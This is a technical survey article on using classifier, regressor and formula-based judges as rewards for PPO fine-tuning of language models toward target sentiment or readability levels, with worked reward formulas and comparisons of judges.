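# Classifier and regression rewards for PPO fine-tuning of language models on graded attributes

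## What the method does and the concepts it needs

Graded attributes are properties of text that come in ordered degrees. A language model can learn to write at the degree a prompt requests, called the target level, such as four stars out of five or a sixth-grade reading level. One way to teach it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a text, a program gives the text a number called the reward, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely. To control a graded attribute, researchers take the reward from a judge, which is a classifier, regressor or formula that estimates the text's level. They have tried this mostly on sentiment and reading difficulty.

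In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite a restaurant review as a four-star review while keeping its content. They used reviews from Yelp, where customers rate businesses from one to five stars. The request has to specify how positive the new review should be, because four-star and five-star reviews are both positive. In their scheme, four stars means "positive" and five means "very positive".

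The steps between levels are small. *Towards Fine-grained Text Sentiment Transfer* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with versions of the sentence "Tasty food and wonderful service." on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The version at 0.9 is "Amazing food and perfect service!!", the one at 0.7 is "Good food and service.", and the one at 0.5 is "Food and service need improvement."

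### One training step

Suppose the prompt contains "Tasty food and wonderful service." and sets a target of four stars. The policy, which is the language model in training, generates "Amazing food and perfect service!!" The judge, a classifier trained on rated reviews, assigns 80% probability to five stars, 15% to four and the remaining 5% to the lower ratings (hypothetical figures). The reward is the probability of the target rating, in this case 0.15. On another try, the policy generates "Good food and service." The judge assigns 60% to four stars, so the reward is 0.6. The update then adjusts the policy's weights so that, after similar prompts, the wording of the second text becomes more probable and the wording of the first less so. Training repeats this cycle over thousands of texts, with every rating used as a target.

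Gu and colleagues built their Yelp judge from DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, about one-twelfth the size of their policy, Flan-T5-large. Their full reward also has terms for vocabulary and preserved meaning. Other judges output a single number. Luo and colleagues used a regressor that scores sentiment between 0 and 1, and for reading difficulty Gu and colleagues used Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based only on sentence length and syllables per word. With these judges, the reward falls as the score moves away from the target. In every case the whole text gets one reward, called a sentence-level reward even when the text has several sentences.

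### Where training starts and how far it can drift

Reinforcement learning works badly when the model has not first been trained on the task. If the model's texts never come near the target level, the rewards are all low and barely distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Researchers therefore usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example outputs. Luo and colleagues measured the effect of such initial training by removing parts of their system. Human raters gave the full version 4.09 out of 5 for matching the requested sentiment. The score fell to 3.74 without reinforcement learning and to 1.30 without the initial training on example pairs.

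A separate SFT stage can be unnecessary if the model is capable enough. Li, Arase and Crespi (2025), in *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition*, started from Phi-3-mini, a small model that could already follow instructions and simplify English sentences.

Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers also set aside a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. For each word the policy generates, the training program compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it. The KL penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reference is often the SFT model,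 the penalty accumulates word by word, and the judge's score comes only at the end.

The penalty is needed because a text can score highly without being good. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, point out that a policy trained only to maximize a sentiment score would end up producing incoherent text. They also note that a reward learned from one kind of text is valid only near that kind of text, so the scores soon mean little if the policy moves away from it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that a larger penalty weight keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one leaves more room to pursue reward.

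Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the rewards to update the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to text, the policy generates a batch of texts, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes several rounds of updates on that batch before the cycle repeats. A second network predicts how much reward the policy can expect. The updates raise the probability of a text's words if its reward exceeds the prediction and lower it if the reward falls short. Reusing a batch greatly reduces how much text the policy must generate, but with older methods it often changed the policy enough to ruin it. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change a word's probability further once it has moved a set distance in the favoured direction from its value when the policy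 generated the batch. On seven robotics tasks, the variant without this limit scored worse on average than random behaviour because its performance collapsed on one of them.

PPO's limit applies within one batch and resets for the next, so many small updates can add up to a large change in the policy. The KL penalty is still needed because it measures the policy's distance from a fixed model.

### Why imitation is not enough

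SFT already teaches a model to respond to a requested level, and it is simpler than PPO and takes less compute. But it trains the model only to predict each next word of an example from the words before it, and never measures the level of text the model generates by itself. In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023) fine-tuned a summariser on prompts that named a reading level, each paired with a summary at that level. They observed that this phase "does not explicitly check" whether the model's own summaries tend to reach the level.

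A model can predict words well and still miss the target level, since a rewritten text shares most of its words with the source. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Lapata, 2017) reports that 73% of the words in the simplified sentences of Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children, came from the originals. In the Wikipedia-based collections, the share was 83%. A model trained by imitation on such data learned to copy, and often returned the source with a few trivial changes.

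The level also belongs to the whole text, so it is hard to supervise one word at a time. Luo and colleagues give "good" an intensity of about 0.7, "not good" about 0.3 and "extremely good" about 0.9. A readability formula can't be applied until the sentence ends. Ordinary training also can't pass the judge's score back through the policy, as it does with prediction errors, because it would need to know how the score changes when each weight changes slightly, and neither a syllable count nor the choice of one word over another varies smoothly. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score.

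SFT would also ideally have parallel texts for training, with the same content written at every level. Yelp has plenty of reviews at each rating, but they aren't versions of the same review. For reading levels, Li and colleagues used the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a six-level scale of language proficiency from A1 to C2. They note that sentence pairs with CEFR labels are scarce and that labelling them takes experts in language education. Newsela does have parallel texts, but editors had to rewrite each of its 1,130 articles four times to produce them. A judge can learn from unpaired texts labelled with a level, and reinforcement learning then needs only source texts and target levels.

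The scarcity of paired texts is a weaker argument than it was in 2019, because a strong language model can now write the missing pairs. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each source text at the other levels, allowing up to ten attempts, and kept a rewrite only if their judge placed it at the requested level. SFT on these synthetic pairs produced a working system. PPO then improved it noticeably on readability but only slightly on star ratings, so how far imitation alone falls short seems to depend a good deal on the attribute.

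These reasons support scoring whole texts during training, but PPO is only one way to use the scores. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, generated up to seven simplifications for each prompt and scored them with a regression judge. They then took a good and a bad candidate from each set and trained on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the good text more probable relative to the bad one without a reward-driven loop. Lambert describes DPO as a simpler solution to the same optimisation problem. He thinks reinforcement learning continues to do better in practice, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify.

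### Levels, preferences and maxima

The best-known form of reinforcement learning for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped produce ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare several outputs and pick the best, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage because they had found that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. A reward model trained this way ranks texts using scores that have no units, and a higher score is always better.

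A judge of a graded attribute either learns from texts already rated on a scale, such as Yelp reviews with star ratings, or applies a formula. Its output has a meaning on its own ("about four stars"), so a program can compare it with a request. The training labels are still noisy. Luo and colleagues note that people disagree more over fine-grained ratings than over coarse ones, and they averaged the ratings of near-identical sentences to compensate. Some judges also use preference-learning methods. Li and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of sentences, but CEFR labels from experts determined which sentence in each pair should score higher.

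The larger difference is where the reward peaks. A reward that measures only positivity ranks "Amazing food and perfect service!!" above "Good food and service," but a reward with a four-star target reverses the order. The policy can miss a target inside the scale by going too high or too low, as in Lambert's introductory reinforcement learning example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 while the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

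Mustakova and Sorokin's training pairs show why it matters whether a text is too simple or too complex for its target level. They simplified Russian texts to A1, A2 and B1, the three lowest CEFR levels. In one version of their data, the good example was the candidate closest to the middle of the target level and the bad example was the one farthest from it. The bad example was the more complex of the two in 99% of pairs at A1, 51% at A2 and 21% at B1. A reward for simplicity alone would therefore have favored the good example almost always at A1 but usually the bad one at B1. Oversimplifying is a real failure for language learners. Li and colleagues appeal to the input hypothesis, which holds that text does not help people acquire a second language if it is too simple or too complex for them.

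The same text can therefore deserve a high reward under one target and a low reward under another. Li and colleagues dealt with this by training a separate policy for each of three bands of levels. Gu and colleagues trained a single policy and put the target in the prompt, which is more convenient but requires the policy to learn what every level means.

### Early work

Dress, Zhang and Lapata's 2017 simplification system, already used a reward that scored whole sentences for simplicity, relevance to the source and fluency. It used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. Training began with imitation, then applied reinforcement learning to the last few words of each sentence and gradually extended it towards the beginning. Users could not request a particular level of simplicity, and the simplicity score compared Dress's output with human-written simplifications, so the system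 still needed parallel text.

Luo and colleagues added the target in 2019. Their model took a requested sentiment value as input, and its reward rose as the regressor's score approached that value. A second reward measured how well the model could reconstruct the original sentence from the new one, which discouraged it from dropping the content. The researchers had no true parallel texts, so they first trained the model on rough pairs matched by shared words. The model was a small recurrent network that learned its vocabulary from scratch.

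In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty to train GPT-2, a pretrained model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one experiment, the reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. In another, the reward came from human comparisons. With both rewards, training raised sentiment as high as the penalty allowed.

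Ribeiro and colleagues added a target level to this recipe in 2023. They kept SFT followed by PPO, the sequence researchers had developed for human preferences, but replaced the preference model with a readability metric and made the reward highest at the requested score. Gu and colleagues reused that reward for readability and used a classifier's probability as the reward for star ratings.

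## Choosing and training the judge

The choice of judge depends mostly on which labels are available. A formula needs no labels. A classifier suits star ratings, which fall into a few categories, and a regressor suits school grades, which are numbers. If some levels have only a few dozen examples, a model trained to compare pairs of texts may do better than either. Each kind of judge makes its own errors, and the policy will learn from them as readily as from the rest of the score.

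### Formulas

The formula for Flesch Reading Ease (FRE) is:

FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A 24-word sentence with 36 syllables averages 1.5 syllables per word, so its Flesch reading-ease score is 206.835 − 24.36 − 126.9, or 55.6. Gu and colleagues divided the scale into four bands: 80 to 100 for elementary school, 60 to 80 for middle school, 40 to 60 for high school and 0 to 40 for college. The example is therefore high-school text. Splitting it into two 12-word sentences without changing any words raises the score to 67.8, which is in the middle-school band.

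A formula takes almost no compute to run and always gives the same text the same score. But it tracks difficulty only loosely, especially in short texts, where a few syllables can change the score a lot. Gu and colleagues give the example "The scientist did careful tests to get correct results," which scores 66. Swapping three words for other ordinary ones ("tests" for "experiments", "get" for "obtain" and "correct" for "precise") lowers the score to 33, which moves the sentence from middle school to college level. A policy can exploit this, as a later section explains.

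Readability formulas are also meant for native speakers reading whole documents, while language learners struggle with different things, as Arase, Uchida and Kajiwara (2022) point out in *CEFR-Based Sentence Difficulty Annotation and Assessment*. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) compared formulas with human ratings on 11 datasets in six languages. Even with the best formula for each dataset, the correlation ranged from 0.16 on Greek language textbooks to 0.74 on French sentences, and it was 0.47 on English medical sentences.

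A program can also learn how to combine formulas. The CEFR judge in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules learned from expert-labelled texts. The best tree used six of the 44 available features: three readability formulas, lexical diversity, pronoun density and average word length.

### Classifiers and the order of the levels

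Gu and colleagues had 130,000 Yelp reviews at each rating for their star-rating judge. The standard loss for training such a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For a four-star review, the loss is 0.51 if the classifier gives four stars a probability of 60%, and 1.90 if it gives 15%. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the average loss.

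Cross-entropy doesn't account for the order of the ratings. The loss is 1.90 whether the other 85% went to five stars or to one star, although mistaking a four-star review for a one-star review is much worse than mistaking it for a five-star review. An ordinal loss penalizes distant mistakes more. A common version replaces the rating with four yes-or-no questions (is it above one star, above two, above three, above four?) and adds up the cross-entropy on each. Predicting five stars for a four-star review gets one answer wrong, while predicting one star gets three wrong.

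Treating the levels as numbers and training on squared error also penalizes distance, but it assumes that the steps are equal. Arase and colleagues rejected regression for CEFR partly because the gaps between levels may be uneven, which makes a score between two levels hard to interpret. Classification had also worked better in their preliminary experiments. They trained with cross-entropy and took the order of the levels into account when testing by using quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between two ratings.

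You can still get a number from a classifier by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. For example, probabilities of 80% for five stars, 15% for four and 5% for three give 4.75. Grossman and Chen prompted language models for a readability rating, without any training, and averaged the digits the model might output, weighted by their probabilities. On all 14 of their datasets, the average agreed with human judgments better than the single most likely digit did, partly because it produced fewer ties.

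### Regressors

In *Controllable Text Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yanamoto, Ikawa and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, as a regressor to predict US school grades. The training data was 236,773 Newsela sentences labelled with grades from 2 to 12. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted and labelled grades, so a three-grade error adds nine times as much loss as a one-grade error.

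Squared error pulls predictions towards the middle of the scale because, when a sentence could plausibly belong to several grades, predicting their average gives the lowest expected loss. The effect shows in the judge's scores for the reference sentences, which professional editors wrote. For grades 5 to 8, the average score was within a quarter of a grade of the label, but the averages were 4.56 for grade 4, 4.07 for grade 3, and 3.78 for grade 2. If the reward for a grade-2 target peaks at a score of 2, it therefore favors sentences that the judge rates as much simpler than the grade-2 references.

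### Rare levels and ranking models

Very easy and very hard sentences are scarce in ordinary text. The training set of Arase and colleagues' CEFR-SP corpus had 8,996 sentences at B1, 535 at A1 and 100 at C2. A plain BERT classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.0% at B1 and only 12.8% at A1.

Giving rare levels more weight in the loss raised the score on A1 to 72.7%, and the average over all six levels from 71.7% to 82.5%. The paper's own design raised the average to 84.5%. It represents each level by three learned points among the sentence representations and favors the level whose points are most similar to the new sentence. Without the weighting, this design also failed on A1 and C2, assigning their sentences to neighbouring levels. Most of the gain over the plain classifier came from the weighting, which is easy to add to any classifier.

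Li and colleagues had even fewer rare examples because they used only the freely available part of CEFR-SP, which left them with 52 training sentences at C2, against 2,479 at B1. They chose pairwise ranking instead of classification. The training program draws one sentence from the target level and one from any other level, and the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-2, scores both. The loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the target-level sentence's score, r₂ is the other sentence's score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the target-level sentence scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

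When C2 is the target, the 52 C2 sentences can form about 370,000 pairs with the other 7,126, so every comparison includes a C2 sentence. This keeps the judge from neglecting the level, but the judge still has only 52 examples from which to learn what C2 writing looks like.

The resulting score is also harder to interpret than a grade. For a middle level, the comparison sentences include both easier and harder ones, so the score reflects resemblance to the target level instead of difficulty, and a new target needs new pairs. The zero point is also arbitrary, because the loss depends only on differences between scores and adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. Li and colleagues used σ of a single sentence's score as the reward, so the same shift would push most rewards close to 1. Anyone using a ranking judge this way should check where its scores fall on labelled sentences.

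### Where the labels come from

Newsela's editors graded whole articles, and Yanamoto and colleagues gave every sentence the grade of its article, but hard articles contain many easy sentences. When Arase and colleagues had experts rate individual Newsela sentences, B1 accounted for 35% of the 86 labels on sentences from grade-2 articles and 36% of the 1,240 labels on sentences from articles for grades 11 and 12. Noise in these sentence grades probably explains much of the error in Yanamoto and colleagues' judge. When they replaced BERT with each of two other pretrained models, the squared error on test sentences hardly changed (3.32 for BERT, 3.36 and 3.37 for the others).

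Expert labels on single sentences fit the task better, but experts also disagree. Arase and colleagues tested eight English teachers and kept the two whose ratings closely matched those of a senior specialist. On 20,000 sentences, the two chose the same level 37.6% of the time and were within one level 88.4% of the time. The researchers kept both labels when they differed by one level and dropped the sentence when they differed by more. In testing, a prediction counted as correct if it matched either label, so the 84.5% average reflects more lenient scoring than a test with one label per sentence.

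Labels can also come from another program. Mustakova and Sorokin wanted to use scores from Textometr, an online tool that estimates the CEFR level of Russian texts, but it had no interface for automatic use. They collected 1,101 texts and trained a regressor to reproduce Textometr's scores. On test texts, the regressor's scores differed from Textometr's by 0.50 of a level on average, which doesn't include any error in Textometr itself.

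Part of the 0.50 appears to be a constant offset. Mustakova and Sorokin report an R² of 0.73 and an explained variance of 0.83. Both measure how much of the variation in the reference scores the predictions account for, but only R² counts a constant offset as error. The mean squared error is 0.51, so the variance of the reference scores is about 0.51 ÷ (1 − 0.73), or 1.9. The gap of 0.10 between the two measures then corresponds to a squared offset of about 0.10 × 1.9, or 0.19. The judge's average score was therefore about 0.4 of a level too high or too low.

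Two datasets can use the same scale but measure different things. In CEFR-SP, a sentence is A2 if an A2 learner can readily understand it. *Ace-CEFR* (Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) labels texts by the level at which a learner could be expected to produce them. Learners usually understand more than they can produce, so the same sentence would tend to get a higher level in Ace-CEFR. A judge for reading material should therefore be trained on labels based on comprehension, as in CEFR-SP.

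### How much text to score

The judge should learn from texts about as long as the ones the policy will write. Kogan and colleagues needed to rate conversational replies, which average around ten words. Existing datasets mostly contained passages of hundreds of words, and splitting these would have repeated the problem of giving single sentences the grade of a whole article. They therefore collected 890 texts averaging 12 words, 198 of them written by language models.

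Going from sentences to documents is easier. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026), an Arabic judge scores each sentence on a 19-level scale, and the document's score is the average. Across essays with CEFR labels, these averages had a correlation of 0.84 with the essay's level. But a text that alternates between very easy and very hard sentences can get the same average as one written evenly at a middle level, and only the second is much use to a reader at that level.

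### Comparing judges on one dataset

Kogan and colleagues tested several judges on the same 445 texts and used another 445 for training. At least two experts had rated each text on a scale from 1 (A1) to 6 (C2), and the researchers averaged the ratings. They compared a linear model based on word and sentence length, a small BERT model, and PaLM 2-L, a large language model from 2023 that they prompted without fine-tuning. A human expert who had not labelled the data also rated the test texts, after studying the guidelines and the training labels. The last column of the table is the square root of the mean squared error, which expresses the error in CEFR levels.

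| Judge | Mean squared error | Typical error in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the median level | 2.37 | 1.54 |
| PaLM 2-L, no examples | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| PaLM 2-L, 64 examples in the prompt | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Linear model | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| PaLM 2-L, average of three runs | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| PaLM 2-L, separate prompts for words and phrases | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| BERT, 445 expert-rated texts | 0.44 | 0.66 |
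| BERT, first trained on 10,000 texts labelled by PaLM 2-L | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The best BERT model beat the human expert by a wide margin, though the comparison somewhat favors the models. The labels were a consensus, and any single expert will differ from a consensus to some degree. The researchers also had experts reconsider the labels behind each main model's 20 worst predictions, but they mention no such review for the human expert's worst ratings. Still, a judge has to predict the panel's consensus, and BERT did that better than one qualified expert from outside the panel.

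PaLM 2-L is old, and current language models would probably do better. But speed matters in reinforcement learning, because the judge must score every text the policy generates. PaLM 2-L took about a second per request, BERT between 10 and 100 milliseconds, and the linear model about 50 microseconds. The last row of the table suggests that a slow judge could instead label a large set of texts once, to train a small model that is then fine-tuned on expert ratings. Mustakova and Sorokin also trained on a program's labels, but they did not fine-tune on human labels afterward.

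The linear model did nearly as well as the human expert on average, but a policy could learn to write text that triggers its mistakes. It cannot distinguish "The cat is here." from "His ire is epic." because the two have similar word and sentence lengths. It rated "to ascertain" 2.4, while the experts rated it 6, and it overrated a plain list of herbal teas because the sentence was long. BERT's errors were less systematic, though it had trouble with misspellings and idioms.

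### Comparing the error with the gap between levels

An error of a given size matters more when the target levels are close together. Yanamoto and colleagues' squared error of 3.32 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.8 grades, while their targets were one grade apart. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their judge would rank the harder of two sentences above the easier one only 65% of the time when the sentences are one grade apart, and 94% of the time when they are four grades apart. Under the same assumptions, the best BERT model on Ace-CEFR would correctly order 88% of pairs one level apart.

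A noisy judge can still train a policy because PPO averages over thousands of texts, which largely cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If the judge scores every text 0.4 of a level too high, the policy learns to write 0.4 of a level too low. On Mustakova and Sorokin's scale, the middle of a level is half a level from its edge, so this error is nearly enough to move a text from the middle of its level into the level below.

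Correlation does not reveal this problem, because a judge that rates every text exactly one level too high still correlates perfectly with the true levels. Grossman and Chen evaluated their judges by correlation and by the ability to pick the easier of two texts, and left the accuracy of absolute levels to future work. Their results help in choosing a judge that ranks texts well, but they don't establish that the texts it rates B1 are actually at that level.

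### Calibration and neighbouring levels

A class-probability reward uses the classifier's probability directly, so the classifier needs to be calibrated. For example, about 60% of the texts to which it gives a 60% chance of four stars should have four stars. Neural classifiers are often overconfident. If nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a text slightly off the target rating earns about the same reward as one far from it, and the policy gets little guidance. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled texts outside the training set. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which rating is most likely.

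Prompted language models can also output a confidence rating with each score. Grossman and Chen asked for this rating on a scale from 1 to 9. On average, the correlation with human labels was 0.167 higher for the most confident quarter of scores than for the least confident quarter. The confidence ratings can therefore help identify doubtful scores, though they are not calibrated probabilities.

A regressor is calibrated if texts at each level receive that level as their average score. Yanamoto and colleagues' judge fails this test at the bottom of the scale, where grade-2 references average 3.78. Moving the peak of the reward to 3.78 would correct the offset, but the judge would still barely distinguish grade 2 from grade 3, because their averages are only 0.29 apart, far less than its typical error.

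Most confusion is between neighbouring grades, and its source can be hard to identify. When Gu and colleagues ran a star classifier on texts that their policy had written for a four-star target, it rated 1,916 of them at five stars. The policy may have written too enthusiastically, or the classifier may have misread good four-star reviews. Finding out which would require human ratings of the same texts.

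### Checking the judge on the policy's own texts

Test scores on human-written text are weak evidence of how well a judge will rate text from the policy. Kogan and colleagues argue that a judge must learn from texts like those the model generates. Rewrites are also harder to judge than texts in a mixed collection, where easy and hard texts often differ in topic and the judge can use that difference as a clue. Two rewrites of one sentence share their topic, so the judge has to rely on the wording.

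Nakamachi, Kajiwara and Arase (2020), in *Text Simplification with Reinforcement Learning using Supervised Rewards*, compared differences in the judge's scores with differences in grade for 323 pairs of simplified versions of the same Newsela sentence. The correlation was 0.473 for a BERT regressor, 0.175 for the Flesch–Kincaid grade level (a formula based on the same two averages as FRE), and 0.034 for SARI (the simplicity measure in the reward of Zhang and Lapata's 2017 system). Earlier researchers had used both Flesch–Kincaid and SARI as rewards for simplicity, although neither reliably identified the simpler of two versions.

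This check should happen before PPO starts, when the starting model can already supply texts and has not yet learned to produce whatever the judge overrates. A few hundred human ratings are enough for a basic acceptance test. The thresholds below are rules of thumb for a judge that outputs a level.

1. Generate about 50 texts for each target level from the same set of sources. Have two people who know the scale rate them without seeing the targets.
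2. Average the judge's scores for the texts at each human-rated level. The averages should rise at every step and stay within a quarter of a level of the human ratings.
3. Collect pairs of texts that share a source and differ by one level in the human ratings. The judge should order at least three-quarters of them correctly.
4. Examine the rarest level separately. The judge should place at least half of its texts there, and most of the rest next to it.
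5. Compare the judge's disagreement with the raters to the raters' disagreement with each other. If the judge's is much larger, it needs better labels or some of the policy's texts in its training data.

If raters often differ by a full level, a better judge won't help, and the targets should be wider. The labels may support only three bands (A, B and C).

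## Turning the judge's score into a reward for a target level

A judge's output depends only on the text, so the training program needs a formula that compares that output with the target level. PPO then compares the resulting reward with the prediction of a second network, usually called the value network. The update depends on the differences between the rewards of different texts, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect once the value network has learned that constant. A useful formula therefore gives a better match a clearly higher reward than a worse one, whether both are close to the target or far from it. Most of the formulas below do this over only part of the scale.

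### Class probability

With a classifier, the simplest reward is the probability of the target level t:

R = p(t)

Gu and colleagues used the classifier's probability for the target level as the reward for star ratings. This reward always lies between 0 and 1 and has no settings to tune. It also distinguishes between texts in the same class. If the target is four stars, a review with a 95% probability of four stars gets a higher reward than one with 60%, so training favors clear four-star reviews over borderline ones.

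The main fault of using the judge's probability for the target level as the reward is that it ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. If the target is four stars, a review to which the judge assigns 0.4 on four stars and 0.6 on five earns 0.4, and so does a review with 0.4 on four stars and 0.6 on one. Their expected ratings, which weight each level by its probability, are 4.6 and 2.2.

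Rewarding the expected rating for being close to 4 fixes this but creates the opposite fault. If a review praises the food lavishly but complains about the service, the classifier might put half its probability on three stars and half on five. The expected rating is then 4, so the review earns the highest reward even though the classifier gives four stars no probability.

A compromise is to give partial credit for neighbouring levels:

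R = Σ p(k) × exp(−(k − t)² ÷ 2)

The sum runs over all levels k. Probability on the target level has a weight of 1, and probability one, two and three stars away has weights of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. The table compares this partial-credit reward with the other two, using the same exponential curve to score the expected rating. None of the systems described here used the partial-credit reward, but it needs only the classifier's ordinary output.

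| Classifier's probabilities | Expected rating | Class probability | Closeness of expected rating | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on four, 0.6 on five | 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 on four, 0.6 on one | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 on three, 0.5 on five | 4.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

In practice, class probability works better than one would expect from the first two rows, because classifiers mostly confuse neighbouring levels. A classifier usually gives four stars some probability for a review that is slightly too enthusiastic, and almost none for a furious one. The reward therefore falls with distance from the target, even though distance isn't in the formula. This effect is lost if the classifier is overconfident and puts nearly all the probability on one level.

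### Saturation, logits and temperature

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z(j) ÷ T)

The sum runs over all classes j, and T is the temperature, normally 1. Probabilities saturate, meaning they barely change once one logit is well above the others.

In Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, the classifier's logits for "this movie was really good!!" are 2.56 for positive and −2.29 for negative, so the probability of positive sentiment is 99.2%. For "this movie was really bad!!", the logits are −2.73 and 2.34, and the probability is 0.6%. Widening the gap between the logits by one unit would raise the first probability by only half a percentage point. Starting from equal logits, the same change would raise the probability from 50% to 73%.

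The judge's score is poorly suited to graded sentiment because a short, ordinary compliment already scores 0.992, leaving only 0.008 for all stronger praise. PPO needs rewards that differ between texts, but mild and strong praise receive almost the same reward.

The tutorial avoids saturation by using the positive logit itself as the reward. Żal, Lu and Gu (2024) describe a similar experiment with a German GPT-2 in *Sentiment- and Keyword-Controllable Text Generation in German with Pre-trained Language Models*. They put the requested sentiment in the prompt and used that class's logit as the reward. They left out neutral reviews to reduce the number of cases, so they never had to reward a middle level.

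A logit has no upper limit, so a more extreme text can always get a higher reward. With several classes, a single logit can also be misleading, because the probabilities depend on differences between logits. Suppose one review has logits of 3 for four stars and 4 for five, and another has 2 for four stars and 0 for five, with the other ratings far below. The first has the higher four-star logit but only a 27% chance of four stars, against 88% for the second.

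The log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), avoid the second problem because they use the probability of the target against everything else. The logarithm of the probability, ln p, is another option, and its value never rises above 0. The three rewards treat the same improvement very differently:

| Change in the target's probability | Gain in p | Gain in ln p | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
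| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

A policy that starts far from the target learns most easily from ln p or the log odds. Near the target, ln p levels off, while the log odds keep rewarding extra certainty, which is rarely useful. But ln p has no minimum, so a probability of one in a million gives −13.8, enough for one bad text to dominate a batch. Clipping solves this by raising any lower value to a chosen minimum. For example, clipping p at 0.001 keeps the reward from falling below −6.9.

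Raising the temperature keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and spreads out the extremes. With T = 3, the two film comments get 0.83 and 0.16 instead of 0.992 and 0.006, which leaves room for stronger praise and criticism. The temperature that gives the most useful spread may differ from the one that calibrates the classifier, in which case the calibrated probabilities are still the ones to report.

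Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect, which can help when the raw scores are too close together. Gu and colleagues used T = 0.01 in their vocabulary reward, which applies a softmax to the similarities between a text's word use and the word use typical of each level. If two levels had similarities of 0.52 and 0.50, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, while a temperature of 0.01 would give them 88% and 12%. At 0.01, a slightly larger gap would push the higher probability close to 100%.

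### Neutral text from a two-class classifier

A classifier trained only on positive and negative reviews has no class for neutral text. TRL's sentiment-control notebook, one of the examples in Hugging Face's *Sentiment Tuning Examples*, builds a neutral target from the positive logit z. The reward is z for a positive target, −z for a negative one, and for a neutral one:

R = 4 − 2|z|

This is a distance reward with its peak at z = 0. Logits from this kind of classifier mostly lie between −4 and 4, and the factor of 2 gives the neutral reward the same range as the other two. The slope is constant, so moving a text towards neutral raises the reward even when the text is far from it.

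A logit of z = 0 means the classifier favors neither positive nor negative, which can happen with mixed reviews and nonsense as well as neutral reviews. The model card on Hugging Face lists three neutral samples with rewards of 0.85, 0.21 and −1.35, which correspond to logits about 1.6, 1.9 and 2.7 away from zero. The sample with the highest reward contains the phrase "a bit of Rocket power.783287". Three samples are too few to measure how common such nonsense is, but the formula does not discourage it. A classifier trained with a neutral class or with star ratings is a better judge for middle levels.

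Romero, in *GPT2-IMDB-neutral (LM + RL)*, used a cruder rule with the same kind of classifier. Clearly negative reviews had logits around −4 and clearly positive ones around 4, so Romero treated the interval from −1.75 to 1.75 as neutral and gave a positive reward to texts inside it and a negative reward to texts outside it. Under this rule, a text at −1.8 gets the same reward as one at −4, so the reward gives PPO no direction toward the interval until some text lands inside it. Before training, Romero's four published samples had logits with absolute values between 2.5 and 4.2. After training, one was at 0.77 and the other three were between −1.89 and −1.94, just outside the interval.

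### The Gaussian distance reward

A regressor or readability formula outputs a number s. Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, used a bell curve centred on the requested Flesch Reading Ease:

R = exp(−(s − t)² ÷ (2w²))

They wrote this as a Gaussian density divided by its peak value, so its maximum is 1. The width w is the curve's standard deviation. Each of their reading levels spanned about 20 FRE points. They set w to half of that, 10 points, so that about two-thirds of the area under the curve lies within 10 points of the target. During training, they drew target scores at random, put each one in the prompt, and used it as t.

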